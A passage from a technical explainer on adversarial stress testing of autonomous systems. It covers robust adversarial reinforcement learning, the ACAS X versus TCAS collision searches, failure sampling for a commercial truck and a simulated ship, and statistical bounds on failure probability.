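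Yang and Ozay add a *neutral player* to represent the differences between their simple model and the real system. Its choices follow from physics, so it helps neither side. Some of the differences depend only on the state and the action, such as the part of air drag that grows with the square of a car's speed. The adversary can calculate these before it picks a disturbance. Others depend on the disturbance, so the adversary has to pick one that works for every value they could take. A failure found in the simple model then also occurs in the detailed one, provided the assumed limits on the differences are correct.

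### Training the system and the adversary together

A designer can also let both players learn. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on five tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, while an adversary learned to push them off balance. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. Training alternated between improving the robot against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot. If the adversary had never changed, the robot could have learned to cope only with that adversary's behavior.

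Even with no adversary present, the best walking robot from adversarial training scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one from ordinary training. For a second robot, HalfCheetah, the best scores were 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without it. On the other three tasks, adversarial training's best scores were equal or slightly lower. Pinto and colleagues then stopped training the robots and trained an adversary against each one, which is a one-player test because only the adversary was still learning. The robots from adversarial training did better in this test, although they had already trained against similar adversaries.

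For their game, Pinto and colleagues state that the order of commitment makes no difference:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\kappa} R(\kappa, \pi) = \max_{\kappa} \min_{\pi} R(\kappa, \pi)$$

where $R$ is the robot's expected total reward. The offset table seems to contradict this, but there each side had to pick a single row or column. If both sides may choose at random and reveal only their probabilities, the order stops mattering. The designer should then use the rule "at least 3" in 2 out of 13 runs, for an average score of 2/13 whichever offset the adversary picks. With an offset of 2, the vehicle would collide in those 2 runs out of 13, so I doubt that any regulator would accept this solution.

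Alternating training may also never settle. In the offset table, the best response to "at least 3" is an offset of 2, the best response to that is "at least 4", and the best response to that is an offset of 0, which leads back to "at least 3". Neural networks change gradually and need not follow this cycle exactly, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) warns that the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find. To address this, it encourages both players to keep some randomness in their behaviour. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) instead treats training as a leader-follower game and restrains the adversary so that the difficulty increases gradually.

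#### Recent results in driving

Driving researchers now often feed the failures from a test back into training, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluation as Evolution*. This training is a game between two players only if the adversary also adapts to the driver. *Adv-BMT* (2025) separates training of this kind, in which the adversary uses the driver's recent runs, from training on a fixed set of dangerous scenarios.

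*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) measures the effect of targeting on two driving planners. The table gives their collision rates in simulations that respond to each planner's actions.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| No added scenes | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
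| Dangerous scenes built against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Targeting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the untargeted scenes, the planner was trained to reproduce the path from the original recording, which did not react to the danger.

A driver learns nothing useful from an adversary that is too strong. Pinto and colleagues had noted that such an adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe the effect on driving. If a collision is unavoidable, every action earns about the same large penalty, so the driver learns to be over-cautious rather than to avoid accidents. They therefore allow only *solvable* scenarios, which at least one driving policy could get through safely.

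They cannot try every policy, so they rely on a rule-based expert driver. Adjusting the scenario generator to the expert's results reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20. The scenarios remained about as dangerous, with an average shortest time to collision of about 0.58 seconds. The complete method, which also picks scenarios to match the current weaknesses of the driver being trained, needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. By their measure, though, 96 per cent of the scenarios were solvable before the adjustment, so removing unsolvable ones may not account for much of the improvement.

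Solvable scenarios resemble starting points outside $D$, but the order of moves is different. A scenario is solvable if some policy survives it, and that policy may be different for each scenario. Suppose the vehicle with the constant offset must advance at least one cell without a collision. Offsets 0 and 2 are both solvable, because "at least 3" works for 0 and "at least 4" works for 2, but no single threshold works for both. So even if every scenario in a training set is solvable, there may be no fixed rule that survives them all.

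The offset example also illustrates why collision rates alone are not enough to judge such training, since a driver that never moves has no collisions. *PCASim* (2026) reports about 30 per cent fewer collisions after adversarial training and also counts timeouts, the runs in which the car fails to finish in time. Timeouts stayed stable, so the car did not become safer just by waiting.

### Software testing as a game

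*Tester versus Bug* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2018) treats software testing as another kind of game, in which the tester chooses inputs and the system chooses outputs. The tester has a specification that lists the outputs allowed after each sequence of inputs, but doesn't know which of them the system will produce. A test case must therefore include a next step for every possible output, which makes it a strategy in the game. Van den Bos and Stoelinga prove that test cases correspond exactly to strategies of a certain kind.

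Their game also needs a rule for when the tester and the system are both ready to act. Suppose a tester has told a printer to print and wants to start a scan before the page comes out. The tester can always do this if inputs take priority, but if outputs do, the page comes out first, so the tester can never check whether the printer can print and scan at the same time. Other versions of the rule allow either to go first, or guarantee that the tester succeeds after a finite number of attempts.

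The printer's program can be as fixed as the vehicle's braking rule, but it counts as a player because the tester has to plan for everything it might do. A falsification search can instead run the same system repeatedly and adapt to what it does. Van den Bos and Stoelinga also cite earlier work on systems with random outputs, a setting testing theorists call a "1½-player game".

### The objection that nature is not malicious

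A winning strategy in the printer game has to succeed even if the printer always responds in the way that most hinders the test. Van den Bos and Stoelinga concede that this is too pessimistic, because real systems are less adversarial. The same objection applies when the adversary represents nature, because wind and sensor noise aren't chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses. Pinto and colleagues use such an adversary, and their method comes from a tradition in control theory that treats nature as an opponent.

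Worst-case play can therefore misstate the risk. Against the worst errors, a vehicle that advances on readings of at least 3 always collides, while in real operation it collides once in 1,000 runs. The result of the game would be the same if the true rate were one in a billion. Worst-case play can also change the design. A designer who considers only the worst case should prefer the rule "at least 4" once the penalty for a collision exceeds three cells of progress. With the real probabilities, that threshold is 1,000 cells. For penalties between the two thresholds, the two calculations recommend different rules.

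Defenders of adversarial testing can reply that the tester controls what the adversary is allowed to do, and therefore which kind of failure the test looks for. A likelihood term makes the adversary look for the most probable failure, and a limit on disturbances makes it look for any failure within that limit. The limit on the adversary's force has a similar role in joint training, where a limit of zero gives ordinary training and a higher limit prepares the robot for rarer and worse conditions.

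I think this reply works for finding faults but not for measuring risk, because neither change lets the tester work out how often failures happen. That requires estimating the failure probability, and nature isn't a player in that calculation.

The objection also fails if the opponent is real. Ahmadi and colleagues consider attackers who send a vehicle false GPS coordinates and adapt to its defences. A disturbance model based on ordinary GPS errors would assign such signals an extremely low probability, so a search with a likelihood term would avoid the disturbances an attacker would choose.

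## Three tests carried through: aircraft, cars and ships

Three published tests show how a tester's choices work together on systems much larger than the vehicle and its obstacle. The oldest is the ACAS X search by Lee and colleagues, done while that software was still in development. The other two were published in 2026, one on commercial software for self-driving trucks and one on a simulated ship.

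### Aircraft: ACAS X in development

In the ACAS X search, Lee and colleagues used random seeds to control the pilots' commands and looked for the most likely near mid-air collision. Every simulated aircraft carried a copy of the prototype, and the simulation advanced in one-second steps.

After ACAS X gave an advisory and the pilot's five-second delay had passed, the adversary could choose only turns and airspeed. The 100 two-aircraft searches found 18 near-collisions, and in some of them the pilot flew opposite to the advisory for those five seconds. ACAS X seemed to handle most pilots who did this, and usually failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive.

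Lee and colleagues also ran 100 searches with three aircraft. They placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. Twenty-five of these searches ended in a near mid-air collision.

Several of the 25 came from the way ACAS X coordinates its advice. When it tells one aircraft to climb, it sends the others a message that stops their software from choosing the same direction. These messages pass between pairs of aircraft, so one aircraft among three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this design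 fault and were working on it, but the search found it without any hints, which is some evidence that it could find an unknown one.

#### Why 18 per cent is not an accident rate

The 18 and 25 per cent are the shares of searches that found a near-collision. Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from a distribution of encounters that were likely to lead to one. The adversary then had 2,000 attempts at each two-aircraft start and needed only one near-collision, provided the search returned it as its best run. The two percentages aren't comparable with each other, because the three-aircraft searches used a different kind of start and only 1,000 attempts each.

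Even a rate from random simulation depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. The Lincoln Laboratory results include a third set of 100,000 encounters, on which ACAS X had about 187 near-collisions per 10,000. That is roughly 100 times the rate for the same version of the software on the set of six million. Turning any of these numbers into a risk per flight would also require knowing how often aircraft get into such encounters.

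#### Why 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is not a probability

Lee and colleagues report a likelihood for each encounter they describe. For the one in which the two aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, it is $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. This figure is a probability density, so its small size does not by itself mean that the encounter will practically never happen.

Long sequences have tiny probabilities even when nothing unusual happens. Any particular sequence of 57 coin tosses has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-18}$, yet everyone who tosses a coin 57 times produces one. The probability of getting about half heads is the sum of the probabilities of a huge number of sequences. Similarly, finding the probability of a near-collision of this type requires adding up all the slightly different flights that lead to one, and the density of a single flight doesn't provide that sum.

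A density also depends on the units. Suppose each of the encounter's 36 steps includes one random vertical speed. Measuring that speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second spreads the same probability over 60 times as many units, so the density at each step falls by a factor of 60. Over all 36 steps, the density of the same flight falls by a factor of about $10^{64}$.

Lee and colleagues call the figure an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It works well for comparing two runs of the same length from the same start, because the units cancel. Comparisons between runs of different lengths are less reliable. A second near-collision, in which one aircraft turns sharply, comes after 48 seconds and has a density of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. This is 12 times the density of the first, but the second run has 12 more steps, so a change of units could reverse their order. The search adds up the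 logarithms of the same densities, so the units could also bias it towards early or late collisions.

#### Testing ACAS X against TCAS

ACAS X was to replace TCAS, so its developers also needed to know whether it failed in encounters that TCAS could handle. A tester could collect failures of ACAS X and replay them with TCAS, but then TCAS's results would not guide the search. *Differential stress testing* runs two simulations during the search, one with each system, and gives both the same seeds. At the end, the adversary receives a single reward that combines $d_1$, the miss distance with ACAS X, and $d_2$, the miss distance with TCAS.

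| With ACAS X | With TCAS | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | Safe | $R_E + d_2$ |
| Safe | Safe | $d_2 - d_1$ |
| Near-collision | Near-collision | 0 |
| Safe | Near-collision | $-R_E - d_1$ |

The reward also includes the log-likelihoods from both simulations, which keep the pilots' behaviour as ordinary as possible. If the two systems give the same advice throughout, the rest of the reward is 0, however close the aircraft come. The adversary therefore has to find encounters where the systems' advice differs.

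Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting points, with 3,000 runs per search, and kept the ten best runs from each search. They then swapped the two systems' roles and looked for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided.

| System that failed | System that stayed safe | Failing runs | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the 39 per cent difference in failing runs. The number of starts is probably a better measure, because the best runs from one search are likely to be similar. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. The evidence is modest, but it agrees with the random simulations, where ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

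Shared seeds don't guarantee that both systems face the same encounter. Once the systems give different advice, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can then produce different manoeuvres. Some differential failures may therefore result partly from what the pilots did after the simulations diverged. Replaying the recorded manoeuvres with both systems, where the advice allows it, would help to separate this effect from that of the advice itself.

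The individual failures were more informative than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts. On one set of 293,101 encounters, it alerted 121,267 times, compared with 252,656 for TCAS. But alerting later is a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one failure, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they can't do so in time, and they cross in altitude. ACAS X then strengthens its earlier advice, which now brings them back together. TCAS gives no advice in this encounter, and the aircraft pass safely.

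TCAS did not handle the pilots' delay in responding well. In one encounter, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gives its advice just as they cross. By the time the pilots respond, the advice brings the aircraft closer together. TCAS reverses it, the pilots again respond late, and the aircraft nearly collide as they cross for the third time. ACAS X gives its advice slightly earlier and does not change it. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because ACAS X has a better method of tracking altitude, since each aircraft receives the other's altitude only to the nearest 25 feet.

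Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X team, and they write that the results contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, which sets the standards for such equipment, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018.

### Cars: a commercial truck with uncertain eyesight

Academic tests of these methods have mostly used simple driving policies, so they don't show how well the methods work on commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an autonomous trucking system with engineers from Torc Robotics. With random sensor errors, a standard academic driver model collided in 40.1 per cent of runs, while the commercial system didn't collide at all.

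The system under test was the truck's driving software, treated as a black box. The environment was a commercial simulator in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At each step the adversary added an error to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and a collision with that vehicle counted as a failure.

#### A noise model taken from a requirement

Real sensors have complicated error distributions that are expensive to measure and that change with the hardware. Warner and colleagues therefore wrote down how much error a sensor would be allowed to have. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation grows with the distance to the other vehicle:

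$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ is the distance across it. If these are in metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and the standard deviation across the road is about 0.23 metres for a vehicle 4 metres to the side.

Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor meeting this requirement produces errors no larger than the model's, so the truck should be at least as safe with the real sensor as in the tests. The results would then still hold after a change of sensor. However, the adversary's reward treats errors as independent over time, so it assigns far too low a probability to a constant error from a badly mounted sensor, even one small enough to meet the requirement. To support this argument, the requirement would also have to limit persistent errors.

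#### Two adversaries for the same truck

Warner and colleagues compared two adversaries. The first used adaptive stress testing with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also rewards some randomness. This adversary was closed-loop, choosing each error during the run to find the most likely collision. A collision scored 0, while a safe run received a penalty of 5,000 plus 1,000 for each unit of the smallest distance between the vehicles.

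The second adversary chose all the errors before the run and then learned only how close the vehicles had come. It aimed to sample from the failure distribution, so that it would return many kinds of failure in proportion to how likely they are. It used *diffusion-based failure sampling*, or DiFS. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to them. In DiFS the examples are disturbance trajectories, and the model takes the desired robustness as an extra input. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* describes the training as a loop:

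1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold below which a chosen fraction of the runs fall, and train the diffusion model on the trajectories together with their robustness.
3. Pick target values between the threshold and failure, and have the model generate a trajectory for each one.
4. Simulate these trajectories to find their true robustness, since the model often misses its target.
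5. Lower the threshold, add the new runs to the collection and retrain the model on the more dangerous ones. Go back to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

The vehicle with the faulty range sensor shows why this helps. Among 500 random runs, about 50 would stop one cell from the obstacle, and probably none would collide. From those 50, the model could learn that a second error of at least 1 brings the vehicle closer to the obstacle. If it then generated 500 trajectories with such a second error and left the third error as random as before, about five would end in a collision.

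The published loop draws from the disturbance model only in the first step. Later batches come from the diffusion model, and the loop does not correct for any drift towards unlikely disturbances, so it is worth checking the likelihood of the results afterwards, as Warner and colleagues did.

#### What the two adversaries found

Both adversaries trained on 1,000 runs. Warner and colleagues then evaluated each on 300 more and compared them with 2,000 random runs.

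| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of collisions | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared relative speed at impact | none | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | none | $0.023 | $0.518 |

Both methods did better than the random simulation even with training included. Each used 1,300 runs in total and took less computing time than the random simulation. Warner and colleagues write that each method found failures in 300 runs, but that figure excludes training.

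Adaptive stress testing looks far more productive, but its collisions largely followed a single pattern and its errors were much less likely. The average log-probabilities differed by 1,379, a factor of about $10^{599}$ in probability, although the runs ended at different times and the comparison has the same weakness as the one between aircraft encounters. The large penalty for a safe run probably led the adversary to learn to cause collisions first and to make its errors likely afterwards. Its average log-probability was −4,506 during training and −2,870 in the evaluation, so it may still have been improving when training stopped.

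Each collision trajectory from DiFS was about as likely as an ordinary random one. As with the coin tosses, there are vastly more ordinary trajectories that end safely, which is why 2,000 random runs contained no collision.

The low collision rate of DiFS may be partly due to the small number of runs it was given. In its original tests, DiFS used 10,000 runs in each round and 50,000 to 100,000 in total. It can also miss types of failure, even though it is meant to capture them. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), unbalanced data made one model overlook failures with vehicles coming from other branches of the road, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario.

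#### Near misses and unavoidable collisions

The 300 DiFS runs contained nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Warner and colleagues calculated that avoiding four of the nine collisions would have required the truck to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can deliver. They classified these four as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

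Both labels may mislead. The required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so an "unavoidable" collision may have been easy to avoid a second or two earlier. In the five planner failures, the planner was using false positions for the other vehicle. It could have stopped the truck in time with the correct positions, so the fault may lie in how heavily it relied on its sensors.

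#### Looking for a pattern in the errors

An engineer can learn little from a list of several hundred errors, so Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, so a few numbers can approximately describe each trajectory. They grouped the components into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario the team tried.

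The errors across the road followed one consistent pattern, while those along the road varied much more. Warner and colleagues concluded that errors along the road have more influence on the outcome. This doesn't follow, because PCA measures how failures differ, not what causes them. In the six failures of the vehicle with the range sensor, the third error is always 2, so PCA gives it no weight, although no collision can happen without it. The first error varies most and becomes the first principal component, but it has no effect on the outcome.

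The truck's results may have the same problem. Warner and colleagues note that a collision requires errors biased to the left, which is an error across the road. The success of the eigenfailures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because converting a cluster back adds the average of all the failures. For the vehicle, that average is (1, 1.5, 2), which would cause a collision without any principal component. Comparing each eigenfailure with the plain average would be a better check.

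The analysis did reveal a flaw in the adversary, which often added needless errors to the right before the necessary errors to the left, making the trajectory less likely. For the truck's developers, the main results are a set of reproducible collisions and the direction of error that leads to them. Warner and colleagues did not study how well these collisions carry over from the simulator to a real truck.

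### Ships: two other vessels as the adversary

Sitorus and colleagues built their simulated ship from separate compiled programs. An autopilot and a speed controller produce commands for the rudder and the engine. The collision-avoidance program, the system under test, either passes these commands on or replaces them. The environment includes the ship's hull, engine and rudder, the wind and current, and two other ships.

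The adversary steers those two ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each, with the angle limited to 30 degrees. It receives the positions, headings and speeds of all three ships, and the rudder and engine commands both before and after the avoidance program processes them. A run counts as a failure if the tested ship hits another ship or stays too far off its route for too long. A collision between the adversary's own two ships doesn't count.

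The avoidance program was simple and written for demonstration. It predicts how soon and how closely each ship will pass, gives each threat a risk score and responds only to the ship with the highest score. It always responds by halving the throttle and turning right by a fixed angle. Sitorus and colleagues knew in advance that it couldn't deal with two threats at once.

#### A reward without probabilities

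Sitorus and colleagues present their method as a form of adaptive stress testing, but it has no model of how likely each course is in real traffic. Their reward replaces the usual log-likelihood with two other terms. One rewards the adversary for aiming at a point where it can intercept the tested ship, and it matters most at the beginning of the run. The other penalises abrupt changes in the angle from one waypoint to the next, and it becomes more important later.

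A crew that sails smoothly towards another ship scores well under both terms, although real crews try to avoid doing that. The adversary's ships also have no collision avoidance. The search is therefore closer to falsification with a preference for smooth courses than to a search for the most likely failure.

#### How many collisions, and how much memory helped

Sitorus and colleagues trained the adversary on 100 traffic situations. They compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a recurrent version of PPO that has memory, and Soft Actor-Critic. After one training run each, the recurrent version caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations, and the other two caused 58 and 54. They then trained each algorithm four more times.

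| Algorithm | Collisions in first training run | Average of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68 | 66.8 | 64 to 69 |
| PPO without memory | 58 | 65.2 | 58 to 71 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 54 | 51.8 | 43 to 57 |

The first run was the worst of the five for PPO without memory. On average, the recurrent version was only 1.6 collisions ahead, and it did worse in three of the five pairings. Its results were more consistent, which is useful when a training run takes five days or more. But the experiment provides little evidence that the adversary needs memory here. The positions and commands it can see may already contain most of the information it needs.

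The 32 situations without a collision in the first recurrent run don't show that the avoidance program handled them well. In two situations where none of the three algorithms found a collision, the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong side to reach the tested ship. All these scores also come from the situations used for training, so they don't show how well the adversary would do in new ones.

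#### A change that only looked like an improvement

In one experiment, Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance program so that it turned left instead of right. The adversary, which had been trained against the original program, then caused 19 collisions instead of 68. A developer who reused an old adversary to check a new version would probably have taken this drop as a sign that the new version was safer.

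But turning left is the mirror image of turning right, so there is no obvious reason for it to be much safer. The adversary had learned to exploit a ship that turns right. Sitorus and colleagues trained it further on a random mixture of both versions, and the number of collisions rose to 55. A fair comparison between two versions therefore requires an adversary trained against each, or a differential search like the one for ACAS X.

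Further training against the original program raised the count from 68 to 70. This gain is well within the variation between training runs, though they describe it as an improvement.

The program's main weakness was known from the start, so its developers learned more about the test than about the ship. An earlier version of the method, with only one adversarial ship, had found near-collisions but no collisions, so adding the second ship may well be why this test found collisions. Repeating the 68 failing runs without the ship that wasn't hit would show how many depend on both adversarial ships.

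### A language model as the planner

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to large language models that make planning decisions. One of its two kinds of disturbance rewords the prompt while keeping its meaning. The state, the likelihood and failure all become harder to define for such a planner. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that random choices in the model's output can lead to different runs from the same starting state, so the tester has to control that randomness or treat it as another disturbance. The likelihood is harder still to define, because it is unclear what population of prompts would give each wording a probability, whereas a tester can measure how often a range sensor is wrong by two metres. Failure remains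 clear if the planner drives a car, since a collision still counts as one. It is much less clear for goals such as "escalate appropriately", which Mirto and colleagues describe as partial and dependent on context.

### The three tests side by side

The aircraft, truck and ship tests differ most in where their probabilities come from, and this limits what "likely" can mean in each.

| | Lee and colleagues: aircraft | Warner and colleagues: truck | Sitorus and colleagues: ship |
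|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Compiled prototypes of ACAS X, later also TCAS | Commercial driving software | Simple collision-avoidance program |
| Environment | Aircraft, pilots, noise-free sensors | Simulated road with a vehicle cutting in | The ship's other parts, wind, current, two other ships |
| Disturbances | Pilots' commands | Errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle | Waypoints of the other ships |
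| Source of probabilities | Model learned from radar data | Requirement for the sensor | None; a preference for smooth courses |
| Failure | Within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Collision | Collision, or too long off the route |
| What the adversary saw | Likelihood, failure flag and distance at each step | Feedback during the run (adaptive stress testing); closest distance afterwards (DiFS) | Positions, speeds and commands, but no internal memory |
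| Goal | Most likely failure | Most likely failure; samples of all failures | Any failure with a plausible course |
| Search | Tree search over seeds | Soft Actor-Critic; diffusion model | Recurrent PPO |
| Result | Failures from 18 of 100 starts with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three | Collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of runs | Collisions in 64 to 69 of 100 situations |
| What the developers learned | Late alerts have a price at high vertical speeds; a known coordination fault reappeared | Which direction of error leads to collisions | An adversary trained on one version can miss the faults of the next |

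## What a failure, or a search without one, allows you to claim

A failing run proves that the simulated system can fail. If the disturbances are discrete and the simulator is deterministic, it also proves that the failure probability is at least the probability of the trajectory that the search found. For example, finding (0, 1, 2) shows that the vehicle with the faulty range sensor collides in at least 0.081 per cent of runs (the true figure is 0.1 per cent), while finding only (2, 2, 2) shows that it collides in at least one run in a million.

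Both claims assume that the failure is real, so the first step is to replay it, and the second is to check the simulator in the situation where the failure happens. Developers usually tune a simulator on ordinary operation, but an adversary pushes it to extremes, where it is least likely to be accurate. The check doesn't require a crash. For (0, 1, 2), an engineer can hold the real sensor one cell from an obstacle and see whether it ever reports 3.

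When disturbances are continuous, a single trajectory has a probability density but no probability, so it gives no lower bound on the failure probability, but a description that covers many trajectories does. In Corso and Kochenderfer's left-turn test, for example, 99.4 per cent of runs with a misleading turn signal ended in a collision. The signal has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, so the failure probability from that starting position is at least 0.001 × 0.994, or about one in 1,000. From another starting position, only 16 per cent of runs that matched the best description they found (the oncoming driver signals or brakes hard at the start) ended in a collision.

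A tester should also look for failures of different kinds. Delecki and colleagues sampled failures of a neural network controller that balances a pendulum and found that the pendulum could fall either way. Falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 and falls in the other −28.1, which suggests that the controller resists pushes better in the second direction.

### Which disturbances caused the failure

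An engineer may want to reproduce a failure or to prevent it, and these aims need different explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds for a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash without the others. A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

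In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two could not have caused it on their own.

The same definitions work for the vehicle if "removing" an error means setting it to 0. In the failing trajectory (2, 1, 2), the second and third errors together are a sufficient explanation, because (0, 1, 2) also ends in a collision. Each of these two errors is also a necessary explanation on its own, because the vehicle parks without it. The first error appears in neither kind of explanation, so the engineer can ignore it.

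Checking every set of obstacles takes too many simulations. Yaacov and colleagues therefore try 50 random removals, rank each obstacle by the size of the smallest removal that included it and changed the outcome, and remove obstacles in that order until the outcome changes. They then discard any removals that weren't needed. With 15 to 19 obstacles, this took fewer simulations than an exhaustive search on every track, but still between 52 and 2,305, so explaining one crash can take as many simulations as finding it.

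Necessary explanations also helped generate similar scenes without the crash. In the simpler of two simulators, random changes succeeded just as often but altered the scene more. On one track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42 with the explanations and 1.03 without. However, the definition requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so a removal that makes it hit a different obstacle counts as a success. An engineer should therefore check the new outcome before calling it a repair.

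### When independent runs find nothing

If no run fails and the tester drew the disturbances at random from the disturbance model, the tester can use the number of runs to bound the failure probability. A system that fails with probability $p_0$ has probability $(1 - p_0)^N$ of completing $N$ independent runs without a failure. For the vehicle, with $p_0 = 0.001$, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent.

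To exclude failure probabilities of $p_0$ or more with confidence $1 - \beta$, the tester needs enough runs to make that chance at most $\beta$:

$$N \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1 - p_0)}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$ and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 2,995 runs. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to certify a set of starting states from which a robot almost always stays safe. The starting states must be drawn independently from one distribution.

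The survey by Corso and colleagues prints a different bound for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \geq p_0] \leq 2e^{-2Np_0^2}$$

| Failure probability to exclude | Exact calculation | Hoeffding bound as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 runs | 18,445 runs |
| 0.001 | 2,995 runs | 1.84 million runs |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million runs | 1.84 trillion runs |

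Both bounds are valid, but a tester who saw no failures has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than a rare failure does, and it doesn't use the fact that there were no failures. As a result, the number of runs it requires grows with $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$, which accounts for a factor of 500 at $p_0 = 0.001$. The 2 in front, which covers errors in both directions, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.23.

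The printed formula also treats the failure probability as random, when only the outcomes of the runs are. The exact calculation shows that a system with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass all 2,995 runs at most 5 per cent of the time. Putting a probability on $P_{\text{fail}}$ itself requires a prior belief, which Corso and colleagues suggest representing with a Beta distribution. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the required number of runs is almost the same, at 2,994. However, that prior implies an expected failure rate of one half, which is implausible for a mature aircraft system.

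The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. The vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 runs, so someone who restarts the count after every collision will eventually get a clean record. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs. The count does start again after a repair, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

### Why an adversary's empty search is different

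The formula doesn't apply to runs that an adversary chose. Suppose an adversary assumes that failures come from single faults and allows at most one non-zero error per run. That leaves seven trajectories, all of them safe. Running each one 1,000 times gives 7,000 runs without a failure, and the formula would put the failure probability below about 0.00043. The true value is more than twice that. The same problem arises when the adversary does find failures. Weng and colleagues point out that testing only the worst cases doesn't give the failure rate that random sampling would.

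When the simulator is deterministic, an adversary's trials that find no failure can prove an upper limit on the failure probability. The seven trajectories have a combined probability of 97.2 per cent, so the failure probability is at most 2.8 per cent. Adding the three trajectories with two errors of 1 lowers this limit to 0.61 per cent. Random sampling would need 488 runs to support the same limit, and only with 95 per cent confidence.

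If the tester then runs the six equally likely trajectories that contain one 0, one 1 and one 2, one of them ends in a collision. After 16 runs, the failure probability must lie between 0.00081 and 0.00208. But this approach works only when a few trajectories account for most of the probability. With 50 sensor readings, even the most likely trajectory has a probability of 0.5 per cent.

### Weighting the adversary's runs

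*Importance sampling* lets the tester estimate the probability of failure from adversarial runs. The adversary samples disturbance trajectories from a *proposal* distribution $q(\mathbf{x})$, which makes failures more common than they are under the disturbance model $p(\mathbf{x})$. The tester then weights each failing run to correct for this.

The derivation takes one line. The failure probability is the sum of $p(\mathbf{x})$ over all failing trajectories, and multiplying and dividing by $q(\mathbf{x})$ leaves it unchanged:

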